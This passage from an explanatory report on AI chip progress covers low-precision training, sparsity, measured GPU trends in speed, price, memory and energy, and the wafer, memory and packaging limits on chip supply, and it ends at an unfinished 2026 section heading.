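| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | about 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | BF16, short runs | under 0.4% |

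### How much faster 4-bit training is

Blackwell can in theory multiply 4-bit matrices four times as fast as 16-bit ones. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) reports the speed of whole training runs on an 8-billion-parameter model. Training in 16-bit BF16 processed 18,800 tokens a second per GPU. Nvidia's 4-bit NVFP4 software reached 27,600, and Hu's fastest custom version reached 37,900, about twice the speed of BF16. The speedup is less than fourfold because the chip also has to compute scale factors, convert and rearrange numbers, and run some steps in 16 bits.

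The faster methods also left the model with a higher loss. One ran 1.98 times as fast as BF16 but ended with a loss 2.11 percent higher. Another, which kept the last four blocks of layers in BF16, ran 1.44 times as fast and ended with a loss 0.87 percent higher.

A developer could make up for the higher loss by training longer, and Nvidia's 2025 experiments give a rough idea of how much longer. An 8-billion-parameter model trained in MXFP4, an older 4-bit format, ended with about one percentage point more loss than one trained in NVFP4, and needed 36 percent more tokens to catch up. If that rate applied to Hu's runs, the extra training would cancel nearly all of the first method's advantage (1.36^2.11 ≈ 1.91) and leave the second about 10 percent ahead of BF16. Hu's runs would probably need less extra training than this, because they were much shorter and loss falls faster early in training.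 Still, the useful gain from 4-bit training is well below the fourfold gain in peak speed.

Some developers use 4-bit numbers only where the benefit is more certain. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that is adapted to 4-bit weights during the last stage of training. The training calculations use FP8, and the finished model runs on the 4-bit weights. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, trained a 671-billion-parameter model on H100-generation chips, which have no 4-bit arithmetic. They calculated in FP8 but used 4 bits to store intermediate results and send them between GPUs, which raised training speed by 12.5 percent.

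### The best precision for training

Several groups have tried to find the best precision by training many small models and fitting a formula to the results. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, used 465 training runs, with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They treat rounding as if it made the model smaller. A model with N parameters, trained with P bits, performs like one with

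N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

parameters, where γ is a constant fitted to the data. There are three identical factors because the weights, the layers' outputs and the attention calculation are all rounded. The formula assumes that the cost of training is proportional to P. Reducing the number of bits is therefore worthwhile as long as the effective size of the model shrinks by a smaller percentage than the cost. The best precision came out at 7 to 8 bits whatever the budget. Going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large to reach the same loss.

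Better rounding methods soon changed this answer. In *Quartet*, Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025) fitted separate penalties for rounding in the forward pass, where it acts like a loss of parameters, and in the backward pass, where it acts like a loss of training data. With their method, 4-bit training beat 8-bit training over a wide range of models, which they say includes models like Llama 3. But they fitted the formula to models of at most 200 million parameters, so applying it to Llama 3 is a long extrapolation.

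*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) concludes that the best precision rises with the amount of compute. If so, results from small models would make low precision look better than it is for large ones. The Nemotron 3 Ultra run is evidence against a steep rise, because its gap was smaller than those in Nvidia's smaller runs. All of these calculations depend on how much time the shorter numbers save. Kumar's and Castro's groups assume in their formulas that halving the bits doubles the speed, but Hu at most doubled the speed by quartering the bits.

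There is little evidence so far that training will benefit from using fewer than 4 bits. *QuEST* (2025) describes a method that trains stably even with 1-bit weights and layer outputs, but 4 bits gave the best results for the same resources, slightly ahead of 3. Going below 4 bits would also save less hardware than earlier reductions did. To multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers, a circuit forms 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products. For 4-bit numbers it forms only four, so most of the remaining hardware is used to add up the results and move data.

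Dally is more optimistic. He told the Singapore audience that Nvidia could go "quite a bit less than four bits", though he would not describe plans for future chips. He noted that some codes use less than one bit per symbol on average. He also suggested storing the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into addition and reduces the worst rounding error of a 4-bit number from 13 percent to 9 percent. He conceded that the step after FP4 will be harder than the step from FP32 to FP16.

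### Sparsity during training

Structured sparsity was designed for networks that have already been trained. During training the weights keep changing, so the chip has to keep recalculating which ones to set to zero. The backward pass also uses the transposed weight matrix, where the zeros no longer fall two to a group of four. *Accelerating Transformer Pre-training with 2:4 Sparsity* (2024) reports the first complete training runs of language models that used structured sparsity to save time, and these runs needed a period of dense training at the end.

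Madhyastha and colleagues at Meta tested how much sparsity a model tolerates. Making both weight matrices in each feed-forward block sparse throughout training raised the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model from 2.758 to 2.844. Making the block's intermediate outputs sparse instead did no harm, because with a suitable design more than 90 percent of them are already zero. The group's best recipe makes the weights and the intermediate outputs sparse for the first half of training, then switches to dense steps. With this recipe, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.755, slightly better than with normal training, and an estimated 1.35-fold speed-up.

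The paper reports a speed-up of 1.39 for a 7-billion-parameter model, but this is inconsistent with the run it describes, which had 10,000 sparse steps and 38,000 dense ones. Even if the sparse steps took no time, the run would be only 48 / 38 = 1.26 times as fast. The speed-ups are also estimates based on timing single multiplications. Sparsity might therefore save at most a quarter of the training time, far short of the doubling of speed in Dally's breakdown. With the hardware's 2-of-4 pattern alone, a very large model would train only about 1.2 times as fast, because the pattern speeds up only part of the work.

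### Joining dies, and what else is left

In 2026, Dally broke down a 5,000-fold gain in speed from Kepler in 2012 to Blackwell. He attributed a factor of 32 to number formats, 3 to manufacturing, 2 to sparsity and 2 to the second processor die, which is new to the list. Those multiply to 384, which leaves about 13 for complex instructions, almost the same as in his 2023 breakdown.

Nvidia had put two processor dies on one board before. Del Sozzo and colleagues list four such products from the 2010s, including the K80. But a relatively slow switch connected the K80's dies, and programmers had to treat them as separate GPUs. Blackwell's purpose-built link is fast enough that programmers can treat its two dies as one GPU. Joining dies can also save money, because small dies are less likely to contain a flaw. Nvidia saves little this way, since each of its dies is already about as large as a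 factory can print.

Joining dies is the easiest of these factors to repeat. Going from Blackwell's two dies to the ten that TSMC's planned 2028 package could hold would add 2.3 doublings, or a little over two years of progress at the pace of Huang's Law. But unlike the other factors, extra dies do not reduce the energy used per operation. At Blackwell's roughly 500 watts per die, a ten-die GPU would use about 5,000 watts.

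The arithmetic could still become more efficient. Nvidia's researchers built a small experimental chip on a 5-nanometre process that does 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, while the H100, on a process of the same generation, does about 5.7 trillion at its peak. The comparison favours the experimental chip because it works with 4-bit numbers and has no large memory system to power. It also reaches that efficiency only at its lowest voltage, where its clock presumably runs near the bottom of its range, at about 150 million ticks a second. A GPU with a clock that slow would need about twelve times as many arithmetic circuits, and therefore much more silicon, to match the H100's speed.

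## Measured GPU progress in speed, memory, price and energy

A growth rate calculated from two chips depends heavily on the choice of chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) avoided that choice by collecting the specifications of 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. They recorded each GPU's peak speed, memory size, memory bandwidth (the bytes its memory can deliver per second), launch price and rated power.

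### One trend line through 102 GPUs

To find the trend in 16-bit speed, the researchers plotted the natural logarithm of each GPU's speed against its release year. Steady percentage growth makes a straight line on such a graph. They fitted the line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope was 0.484 a year, and e^0.484 = 1.62, so speed grew by 62 percent a year. They did the same for the other quantities, then repeated the analysis with only the fastest GPU of each year.

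| | Growth per year, all GPUs | Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Growth per year, fastest GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.4 years | 127 times | 69% |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.7 years | 63 times | 58% |
| 64-bit speed | 40% | 2.1 years | 29 times | 41% |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 years | 8 times | 30% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years | 8 times | 30% |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 years | 4 times | 23% |
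| Rated power | 4.6% | 15 years | 1.6 times | 8.6% |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years | 31 times | about 38% |
| 16-bit speed per watt | about 55% | 1.6 years | 80 times | 55% |

These speeds are dense peaks. Counting structured sparsity raises the growth of 16-bit speed to 73 percent a year.

The price data are the weakest part. Nvidia seldom announces an official price for its best GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own, so the researchers relied on hardware databases and other websites. They found no usable price for about a third of the GPUs and left those out of the per-dollar figures. The results are still consistent, since dividing the growth in speed by the growth in price gives 1.62 / 1.15 = 1.41, the same as the trend in speed per dollar. The prices are not adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would raise the gain per dollar by a few percentage points.

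Precision also changes within each trend. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds for older models in the 16-bit trend. The 32-bit trend includes a smaller change in 2020, when the matrix units began to handle 32-bit work in the less precise TF32 format.

Nvidia's speed at 64 bits, which matters for some scientific simulations but hardly for AI, peaked with the H100 in 2022. It has since fallen, apparently because Nvidia used the transistors for shorter formats. By 2025 the best GPU from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64 bits. At 16 bits, where the two companies compete for AI customers, AMD went from a fifth of Nvidia's speed in 2017 to 12 percent faster in 2025. Rapid progress at 16 bits is therefore not unique to Nvidia, but it partly reflects a decision about how to use transistors.

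### The gap between 62 percent and Huang's Law

The MIT group calculates that the 1,053-fold gain from 2016 to 2024 in Huang's Computex figures equals growth of 138 percent a year. Over ten years, that rate would produce about 46 times as much growth as the MIT trend.

About two-thirds of the gap, measured in logarithms, comes from the number formats and sparsity. Without their combined factor of eight, the gain is 1,053 / 8 = 132-fold, or 84 percent a year. (The second die in Blackwell does not contribute to the gap, because the MIT group also counts two joined dies as one GPU.)

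The remaining difference, between 84 percent and 62 percent, depends on which years and GPUs are included. Huang's comparison starts with the P100, just before Nvidia added matrix units, and includes only the flagship of each generation. The MIT trend starts nine years earlier and includes many cheaper and slower GPUs. It rises to 69 percent when only the fastest GPU of each year is counted.

Huang's figure is accurate for a customer who switched from 16-bit to sparse 4-bit arithmetic. The MIT group mainly objects that number formats can't keep getting shorter, so a rate that includes the gain from shortening them is a poor guide to later chips. Their own rate has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it includes the one-time gain from adding matrix units. From the A100 in 2020 to Rubin in 2026, 16-bit speed grew 12.8-fold, or 53 percent a year.

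### Why Epoch AI's estimate was lower

*The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) used Epoch AI's data on more than 170 chips and found that 16-bit speed grew by only 36 percent a year. Over 18 years, growth of 62 percent a year would produce speeds 24 times higher than growth of 36 percent.

The choice of chips in the sample explains part of this. Epoch AI includes any GPU or Google TPU (tensor processing unit, Google's own AI chip) that developers used to train a notable model or that a major cloud company rents out for AI. The sample therefore includes desktop graphics cards and some rare chips, and each counts as much in the trend as the H100.

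How each study treats matrix units probably matters more. Epoch AI fits separate trends to the speed of matrix units and the speed of a GPU's ordinary cores. Rahman mentions matrix units as a source of "additional improvements" on top of the 36 percent. The MIT group uses the speed of matrix units or ordinary cores, whichever is faster, reasoning that the two compete for space on the chip. In the MIT data, 16-bit hardware and then matrix units raised speed about tenfold around 2016 and 2017, which makes the whole trend line steeper.

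A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose that speed grows by 36 percent a year for 18 years, with a single tenfold jump in the middle. The least-squares line through all the points then has an extra slope of

1.5 × ln 10 / 18 = 0.19 a year

and 1.36 × e^0.19 = 1.65. (The factor of 1.5 appears because a jump in the middle of a series tilts the line more than the same growth spread evenly would.) So the jump alone could turn Epoch AI's 36 percent into 65 percent, slightly more than the MIT group found. The two samples differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that pooling explains the entire gap, but it is large enough to.

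Both methods are reasonable. Somebody buying a GPU for AI should count the matrix units, because they are part of the purchase, but somebody measuring how quickly the same kind of circuit improves should leave them out. Epoch AI's more recent estimate for AI chips, 1.6-fold a year since 2015, is almost the same as the MIT figure.

The economists Martin Baily, David Byrne and their coauthors found still slower growth, with 32-bit speed rising 23 percent a year, prices falling 1 percent and the cost of a given speed falling about 24 percent. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the economists used a public database of laptop, desktop, workstation and datacenter GPUs that mostly lists the speed of the ordinary cores.

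These three rates don't quite match. If cost falls by 24 percent, speed per dollar grows by 1 / 0.76 = 1.32, or 32 percent. But a 23 percent rise in speed and a 1 percent fall in price give only 1.23 / 0.99 = 1.24, or 24 percent. Economists often give growth rates as differences in logarithms, which add up (23 + 1 = 24). If these rates are too, speed per dollar grew by 27 percent a year.

| Growth per year | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Epoch AI | Baily and coauthors |
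|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 36% | not given |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 28% | 23% |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 30% | not given |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 31% | 30% | 24 to 32% |

The estimates of 32-bit speed differ by a factor of two, but those of 32-bit speed per dollar nearly agree. The speed and price of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs both rose faster than those of other chips, so speed per dollar depends less than speed on which chips are included, at least at 32 bits.

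### What buyers got for their money

All of these trends count each model once, however many units the maker sold. The MIT sample has fourteen versions of Kepler, the 2012 generation, and only seven of Hopper, the H100's generation, even though customers spent far more on Hopper. Epoch AI has a measure based on actual purchases since 2023. For each quarter, it divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold by the total amount paid for them, in 2025 dollars.

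Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the bits in each number therefore shows no improvement on this measure. For example, an H100 scores the same for 2,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits as for 1,000 trillion at 16 bits.

On this measure, performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025 (90 percent confidence interval, 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years. The quarterly averages below come from Epoch AI's sales and price estimates and are scaled so that an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 equals 1. Blackwell here includes Blackwell Ultra.

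| Quarter | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Share spent on Blackwell | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2024, second | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024, fourth | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025, first | 42.0 | 47% | 1.60 |
| 2025, third | 50.9 | 72% | 2.27 |
| 2025, fourth | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Performance per dollar was almost flat while customers were buying H100s, then more than doubled as they switched to Blackwell. It was nearly flat again by the last quarter, when most of them had switched. The annual rate of 49 percent is an average over this one large step, and the fitted line slightly overstates the step. From the first quarter to the last, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over two and three-quarter years, or 40 percent a year.

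Export controls also partly explain the flat period. In the second quarter of 2024, a tenth of the spending went on the H20, a chip Nvidia had slowed down so it could sell it in China. The H20 offered only 0.31 on the same scale. Without it, that quarter's average would have been 1.05.

The later gain depends partly on 4-bit arithmetic. Blackwell Ultra is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, instead of the usual two times. Epoch AI appears to use the 4-bit figure, because only that figure produces its reported 200-fold gain over the P100. A customer who needs 8 bits gets a third less from Blackwell Ultra than the measure implies. If everyone needed 8 bits, the average for the last quarter would be about 1.9 instead of 2.32.

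Nvidia's profit margin lowers the average. Epoch AI uses the price the chip's owner paid, which for Nvidia's customers includes Nvidia's margin. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay their manufacturing partners considerably less. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 on the same scale, and the GB300, which combines Blackwell Ultra GPUs with Nvidia's CPU, scores 2.33. The GB300 would match the TPU if Nvidia cut its price by 60 percent. An outside customer could not buy or rent a TPU at Google's cost, so the gap reflects who keeps the profit as much as differences in engineering.

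These in-house chips make the average higher but have not caused its growth. The average for Nvidia's chips, counting only those Epoch AI lists separately, rose from 0.75 in early 2023 to 2.13 at the end of 2025, a slightly larger gain than the whole market's. Margins could affect the trend in future, however. If competition forced Nvidia to cut prices, performance per dollar would rise without any change in the chips.

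Epoch AI stopped the series at the end of 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete, so the series doesn't show whether the trend continued in 2026. The obvious next test is Rubin, which began shipping in August 2026, about fifteen months after the GB300. At 49 percent a year, performance per dollar should have grown 1.65-fold in that time. Rubin's 4-bit speed is 2.3 times Blackwell Ultra's, so it keeps to the trend if each GPU costs no more than 1.4 times as much as Blackwell Ultra.

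Competing chips are also getting cheaper to use. Amazon's Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300 on a benchmark of AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026). In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, the older Trainium2 had a 1.9-fold advantage over the GB300 on paper. The benchmark suggests that such an advantage can carry over to real use, but it compares two makers and provides little evidence about the trend over time.

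### Waiting for memory

Memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed, a mismatch that engineers call the memory wall. It matters most when a language model is generating an answer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the figures for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs.

At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 billion bytes. The model generates one token at a time, and the GPUs have to read all the weights from memory for each token. Together, the GPUs can read 576 trillion bytes a second, so this takes 500 billion / 576 trillion seconds, or 0.87 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one user's token takes at most 0.0005 milliseconds.

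The operator therefore serves many users at once, so that the GPUs read the weights once to produce a token for each user. But the GPUs also have to read each user's cache, which stores results from that user's conversation so far and can't be shared with other users. For a conversation of 8,500 tokens, the cache is about 280 million bytes.

| Users served at once | Reading weights (ms) | Reading caches (ms) | Arithmetic (ms) | Arithmetic as a share of reading time |
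|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 37% |

With 100 users, the matrix units are idle about 95 percent of the time. Doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly halve the time per token, while doubling the speed of the matrix units would leave it almost unchanged.

A model can process all the tokens of a user's question together, so one reading of the weights serves thousands of tokens and the speed of arithmetic becomes the limit. Operators therefore process new questions while the matrix units would otherwise be idle. In Epoch AI's example, with questions of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, this keeps the matrix units fully busy once the rack serves about 870 users. With questions of 25,000 tokens, 130 users are enough.

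Speculative decoding also reduces how often the model's weights must be read from memory. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the predictions are right, one reading of the weights produces several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this makes generating text about three times as fast, and raises total output 1.6- to 2-fold once the time spent processing prompts is included.

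Comparing Nvidia's H200 with its H100 is close to a controlled experiment on the memory wall, because the chips have the same processor die and the same peak FLOP/s, but the H200 has more and faster memory. According to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as many tokens a second on Llama 70B, a language model from Meta. A chart of peak FLOP/s would not show this improvement.

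In the MIT data, 16-bit speed per unit of memory bandwidth grew by 32 percent a year, doubling every two and a half years. Speed also grew faster than bandwidth in an Epoch AI analysis of a wider range of chips, reposted by ALLPCB, with speed doubling every 2.3 years and bandwidth every 4.1. The gap would be wider if Nvidia had not switched its best GPUs in 2016 to HBM, stacked memory placed next to the processor. The switch more than doubled their bandwidth in one generation, although the first GPUs with HBM had less memory than some older models.

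Memory bandwidth has roughly kept pace with arithmetic speed in some recent generations. From the H100 to the original Blackwell, bandwidth per GPU rose 2.4-fold, from 3.35 to 8 trillion bytes a second, while speed at 16 and 8 bits rose 2.5-fold. Shorter numbers also help, because each byte carries more of them. The H100 can do about 600 8-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one 8-bit number, and the equivalent figure for the original Blackwell at 4 bits is 625. The gap widened again with Blackwell Ultra, which reaches 940 because it has faster 4-bit arithmetic but the same bandwidth.

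Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that memory bandwidth across all AI chips in use was growing 4.1-fold a year and compute 3.4-fold. Buyers and designers seem to have prioritized memory bandwidth because it was the bottleneck.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

For 16-bit training, achieved speed has roughly kept pace with peak speed. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. In Hu's experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model on Blackwell, each GPU processed 18,800 tokens a second in 16 bits:

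6 × 8 billion × 18,800 ≈ 900 trillion FLOP/s

That is 36 percent of Blackwell's dense 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion. Well-tuned software reached about 30 percent on BERT in 2020, on a much older GPU. The two results come from different models and programs, so the small improvement may not mean much, but there is no sign that newer GPUs use a smaller share of their peak 16-bit speed.

At 4 bits, much more of the peak speed goes unused. Hu's fastest version processed 37,900 tokens a second, or about 1,800 trillion FLOP/s, which is 18 percent of the 4-bit peak. Calculating growth with the 4-bit peak for newer chips therefore overstates progress in training speed by roughly a factor of two, compared with using 16-bit figures throughout.

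For inference, Epoch AI checked its calculations for the 72-GPU rack against 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, an earlier version of the model. In the best fit, GPUs reached 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed when arithmetic was the limit, and 30 percent of their peak memory bandwidth when memory was the limit. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes the time GPUs spend sending data to each other. Accounting for these losses and a small fixed delay per token lowered the rack's estimated output from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

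Peak speed is an especially poor way to compare chips for inference, and it can overstate or understate the difference between them. *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that the GB300 had 20 times the performance of Nvidia's Hopper generation on a benchmark of AI agents. Its peak speed is only 7.5 times that of the H100, even with 4-bit numbers on the GB300 and 8-bit numbers on the H100. Agents build up long histories as they work, so they benefit from the GB300's extra memory and from faster links that let 72 GPUs share one model.

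In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which considers memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Li combined the index with sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. The chips could therefore do 1.8 times as much of this work per unit of 8-bit compute as a year earlier.

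Trends based on peak speed don't show that gain. It applies to running agents and would be smaller for work that depends mainly on large matrix multiplications, such as training. The index is a model of how chips should perform, so its results depend on the kind of request assumed.

### Operations per watt

In the MIT group's trend for the fastest GPUs, 16-bit speed per watt grows by 55 percent a year, doubling every 1.6 years. Epoch AI finds slower growth for leading AI chips, at 29 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.7 years. The tenfold jump around 2016 and 2017 affects the MIT trend here too, because matrix units raised speed far more than power use.

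Progress at constant precision has been slower since then. The H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Blackwell Ultra, released three years later, is rated at 1,100.

| Peak operations per second per watt | H100 (2022) | Blackwell Ultra (2025) | Gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 trillion | 2.3 trillion | 1.6 times | 17% |
| 8-bit | 2.9 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 1.6 times | 17% |
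| Shortest format on each chip | 2.9 trillion | 13.6 trillion | 4.8 times | 68% |

At 17 percent a year, efficiency takes four and a half years to double. This rate is based on only two chips, and one of them, Blackwell Ultra, makes progress look slower because Nvidia designed it mainly to improve 4-bit work. The original Blackwell had the same 16-bit speed a year earlier and used slightly less power. Even so, most of the recent gain in efficiency has come from using numbers with fewer bits, so a developer who trains in 16 bits gets little of it.

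Rated power is also a rough measure of the electricity a GPU uses. It is a limit used to design the cooling, and is typically about two-thirds of a chip's maximum draw, according to Hennessy and Patterson's textbook. Peak speed assumes the boost clock, which would soon push the GPU past its rated power. Dividing peak speed by rated power therefore gives an efficiency that no GPU can sustain, though the error matters less for a trend if it stays about the same from chip to chip.

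On inference, the energy efficiency of whole systems, like their speed, can improve far more than the chips' peak figures. In Nvidia's own tests on agent tasks, Rubin racks produced up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as GB300 racks, a figure for the most favorable case (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). Rubin's peak 4-bit speed is only 2.3 times as high, so most of that gain must come from something other than faster arithmetic.

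From 2007 to 2025, GPU speed per watt grew faster than speed per dollar, because prices rose faster than power consumption. If electricity prices and the working life of a GPU stay the same, the purchase price makes up a growing share of the cost of each operation. Del Sozzo and colleagues infer this shift from the two trends and have not yet checked it against what data centres spend. They also expect demand for more powerful hardware to shorten the working lives of the best AI chips, which would raise the purchase price's share further.

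## What limits how many AI chips can be made and run

The supply of AI computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each one. Moore's Law and Huang's Law describe individual chips, so they don't cover the number of chips that TSMC and its suppliers can make or that data centres can power.

### More chips or faster chips

Epoch AI adds up the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents. For each type of chip, it divides the dense peak speed at 8 bits by the H100's and multiplies by the number sold. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei) had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the combined speed of these chips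 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Most of the estimates for individual types of chip could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

The computing power sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI notes that signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026. One Rubin GPU counts as 8.75 H100s and one Blackwell as 2.5, so the computing power sold could jump even if Nvidia makes no more chips than before.

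Speed per AI chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If total computing power has grown 2.5-fold a year, the number of chips has grown about 1.56-fold a year (2.5 / 1.6), so faster chips and more chips each account for about half of the growth.

This split overstates the contribution of faster chips, because a chip is often faster only because it is bigger. Blackwell's second die accounts for a factor of two in its 2.5-fold speedup. Spending on components can be used to estimate how much of the growth came from using more silicon. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used $22 billion worth of chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. Logic dies, which do the computing, made up 13 to 14 percent of the cost throughout, so spending on them more than doubled. If wafer prices stayed constant, as Epoch AI assumes, the number of wafers also roughly doubled. Most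 of a 2.5-fold rise in 8-bit computing power therefore came from using more silicon, and only a little from getting more out of each wafer.

Google's TPU shipments in 2026 also gained more computing power from additional chips than from faster ones. Broadcom, which helps Google develop its TPUs and supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter, which Epoch AI puts at 65 percent more than in the second. The combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled, so the average chip was only 2 / 1.65 = 1.21 times as fast.

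### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip starts as part of a logic wafer at TSMC. A wafer has about the same area as 86 H100 dies, but it yields fewer working dies because some would extend past its round edge and others have flaws. Testing the finished wafer and cutting it into dies takes one to four weeks. Each Blackwell Ultra needs two logic dies.

Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking DRAM dies. Blackwell Ultra carries 288 gigabytes of it. The memory has to reach TSMC before the next step, advanced packaging, can begin. TSMC's process, CoWoS, places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with far denser wiring than an ordinary package. A failure at this step can ruin working dies and memory. Packaging, final assembly and testing together take about eight weeks.

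Epoch AI estimates that TSMC completes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the designer sells the chip, with a range of eight to fourteen weeks. The wafer for a chip sold at the end of December would therefore have been ready in mid-October. Adding capacity by building a new logic chip factory takes two to four years, and sometimes longer.

The scarcest component limits how many GPUs the industry can make. If there are enough processor dies for 2 million GPUs and enough packaging for 1.8 million, but enough memory for only 1.5 million, the industry can make 1.5 million. Extra dies would not help until more memory arrived, unless the designer put less memory on each GPU.

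### Packaging and memory in 2025

In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers, according to Epoch AI.

| Component | World supply for chips made in 2025 | Share the four designers used |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers (3 to 5 nanometres) | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
| HBM | $31.6 billion | over 90% |
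| CoWoS packaging | 580,000 to 625,000 wafers | over 90% |

The four companies therefore used about 400,000 logic wafers but more than 500,000 packaging wafers. A package takes up more area than the processor dies inside it because it also holds the memory.

None of these quantities is public, so Epoch AI estimated them from company accounts. It divided each designer's revenue from AI chips by an average price to estimate the number sold, shifted the numbers back in time to allow for production, and added the chips and parts in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. It then used die sizes, yields and memory per chip to calculate the components used. To estimate the supply of logic wafers, Epoch AI started with TSMC's revenue from 3-nanometre wafers, which was $8.01 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At an estimated $20,000 each, that is 400,000 wafers. TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's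 advanced capacity, so the world total was about 445,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000 for TSMC.

The shares imply that the supply of transistors did not limit AI chips that year. To double their output, the four designers would have needed another 12 percent of the world's logic wafers, about a seventh of what all other customers used, and they could have outbid phone and laptop makers for them. They could not have doubled their packaging supply this way because they already used nearly all of the world's capacity.

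The shares alone are weaker evidence for memory than for packaging. Epoch AI compares packaging demand with the capacity of TSMC's lines, so a share near 100 percent means the lines were nearly full. But it measures HBM supply by total sales, so a high share shows only that few others bought HBM. The share would be just as high if the factories had been running at half capacity. Other evidence indicates that they were busy, since all three makers had sold nearly everything they could produce, and customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

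The component in shortest supply also changed during the year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then became the main limit as TSMC expanded its packaging lines and the four designers' share of those lines fell to between 80 and 85 percent.

| End of year | CoWoS capacity (wafers per month) | Growth at the midpoint |
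|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2026 (expected) | 90,000 to 110,000 | 1.4 times |

Memory was becoming by far the largest cost. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion rise in component spending from 2024 to 2025, mainly because designers sold more chips and put more memory on each. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra has more than twice the H200's 141 gigabytes.

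| Share of component cost | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% | 63% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% |
| Other parts | 15% | 9% |

The estimates for memory could be off by about four percentage points in either direction if only the price of memory is uncertain, and by about ten if the prices of all components are. The 11-point rise is therefore likely but not certain.

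AI companies can afford expensive memory. They spent between $42 billion and $60 billion a quarter on AI chips in 2025. Components made up roughly a quarter of the chips' price, and memory alone about a sixth. If the price of HBM doubled and Nvidia passed on the increase dollar for dollar, a GPU would cost about 16 percent more. Phone makers have much thinner margins, which helps explain why they were outbid for memory.

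### Logic wafers and memory in 2026

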